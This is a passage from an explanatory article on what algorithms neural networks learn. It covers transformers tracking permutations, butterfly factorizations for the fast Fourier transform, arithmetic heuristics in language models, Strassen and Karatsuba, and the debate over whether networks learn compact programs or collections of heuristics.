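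The scan needs fewer rounds than multiplying from left to right, but more multiplications. For 100 rearrangements, it takes 573 multiplications in seven rounds, compared with 99 multiplications in 99 steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in parallel, so saving rounds matters more than saving multiplications. Most of the experiments used a Pythia model with 12 layers, far too few for 99 steps.

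Li and colleagues found two mechanisms. Some models' behavior matched the scan. Others first determined whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, then narrowed down the rest with a scan-like method. Changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned.

Two kinds of tests support these descriptions. In the first, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then restored the model's internal values for part of the sequence at one layer. The length of the part they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth. In the second, they trained simple classifiers to read the current order from the internal values, and the share of positions where the classifiers succeeded also grew roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues stress that a scan must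 produce these patterns, but other mechanisms might produce them too.

The learned method was less general than the algorithm. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply, although a scan with 12 rounds could in principle cover 4,096 steps. Models with the even-or-odd shortcut usually failed at shorter lengths. The experiments also don't show whether a model combines two rearrangements by multiplying matrices, by comparing positions as in the circuits for S₅, or in some other way.

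### Learning the fast Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform converts a list of n numbers into n others that measure how strongly the list oscillates at different frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the direct method takes about n² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform splits the list into even and odd positions, transforms the halves separately and combines the results. Repeating this split within each half, as Strassen's algorithm does with matrix blocks, reduces the number of multiplications to about n log n.

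For four numbers, two rounds of sums and differences are enough:

- s = x₀ + x₂, d = x₀ − x₂, t = x₁ + x₃, e = x₁ − x₃
- X₀ = s + t, X₁ = d − ie, X₂ = s − t, X₃ = d + ie

Here i is the square root of −1. Each round is a matrix with two nonzero entries per row. For n = 1,024, ten such matrices have 20,480 nonzero entries in total, while the single matrix of the direct method has 1,048,576.

*Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations* (2019) builds this pattern, known as a butterfly, into a trainable model. The researchers thus supplied the structure of the fast method, and training found the values of the nonzero entries. The model recovered well-known transforms and ran at a third to a fifth of the speed of software written specially for them.

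Without that structure, examples alone do not favor the fast method. A network with one layer of weights and no hidden units has only one exact solution, the full matrix of the direct method. A network with several dense layers could represent the transform either as the butterfly or with weights that contain no zeros, and the training loss would be the same. Similarly, a network with more than seven product units for 2 by 2 matrices could represent Strassen's method or one that uses more products, with the same loss.

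### Arithmetic and matrix products in language models

*Sequential Group Composition* cites several studies that found Fourier features, the building blocks of the clock and pizza algorithms, in large language models doing arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues instead traced most of the models' accuracy on short arithmetic problems to a small set of units. Each unit responds to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and raises the scores of matching answers. They call this a "bag of heuristics". The two findings are compatible if some of the patterns are periodic, since a unit that responds to a range of positions on a circle is also a simple heuristic.

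Long multiplication has a fast algorithm closely related to Strassen's. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes 16 products for two four-digit numbers. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found how to multiply two-digit numbers with three products instead of four, and applying his method twice reduces the 16 products to nine. Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned four-digit multiplication from written steps, which they gradually removed during training, in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). The model's attention stored products of pairs of digits and retrieved them later, which resembles the school method. A model trained only on problems and answers failed to learn the task.

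François Charton tested transformers on matrix multiplication itself in *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021). The models took two matrices as a sequence of symbols and output their product, and an answer counted as correct if it was within a set tolerance. The study measured accuracy and did not try to identify the method the models used.

None of these studies tested a large language model for Strassen-like structure. Such a test would have to find one of Strassen's products, such as (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and show that changing it alters the answer as Strassen's formulas predict. Finding the sums alone would not be enough, because if each entry of a matrix can be recovered as a weighted sum of a model's activations, then so can a₁₁ + a₂₂, whether or not the model uses it.

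### Compact programs or collections of heuristics

Some researchers take results like these as evidence that training produces compact programs, methods made of a few reusable steps that work on inputs outside the training data. Modular addition supports this view well. A transformer trained on 30 percent of the pairs learned a method that can be described in a few lines of trigonometry, and that description gave a lower loss than the network itself. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a very different system, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

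Swaroop's experiments with wrong labels are perhaps the most striking support. With 30 percent of the training labels replaced at random, the trained networks were right on only 0.40 percent of the unseen pairs. Swaroop then replaced each unit's weights with ideal waves based on that unit's frequency and phases, which raised the average accuracy to 95.8 percent. Doing the same to random weights did not produce a working network, so most of the method must already have been present in the trained networks.

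Others think that training assembles many partial heuristics, none of which solves the task alone, and the same networks provide evidence for this too. One circle of the pizza network was right for fewer than a third of the pairs, and a single ReLU unit contributes more noise than signal. In the voting analysis, false peaks remain even when the units are perfectly balanced. Language models that tracked rearrangements often relied on an even-or-odd shortcut, and their accuracy collapsed on sequences longer than those in training, where a program for the same task should still work.

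The disagreement is partly about scale, because a single ReLU unit that adds two cosines is a crude heuristic, but hundreds of them together follow the clock formula. The readings can be tested on unfamiliar inputs, where a true program should keep working and a collection of heuristics should fail. Modular addition is a poor test because it has only n² possible input pairs. The rearrangement task is a better one because its sequences can be any length, and its results favour heuristics, or at least an incomplete program.

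Neither reading predicts that a network will learn Strassen's method when it has the capacity for another. A collection of heuristics doesn't need exact cancellation if the correct output only has to be the largest. A preference for compact programs wouldn't necessarily favor Strassen's method either, because a program can be short but need many operations. The schoolbook rule, for example, fits in one line but uses more multiplications than Strassen's method, which takes a list of seven formulas to describe.
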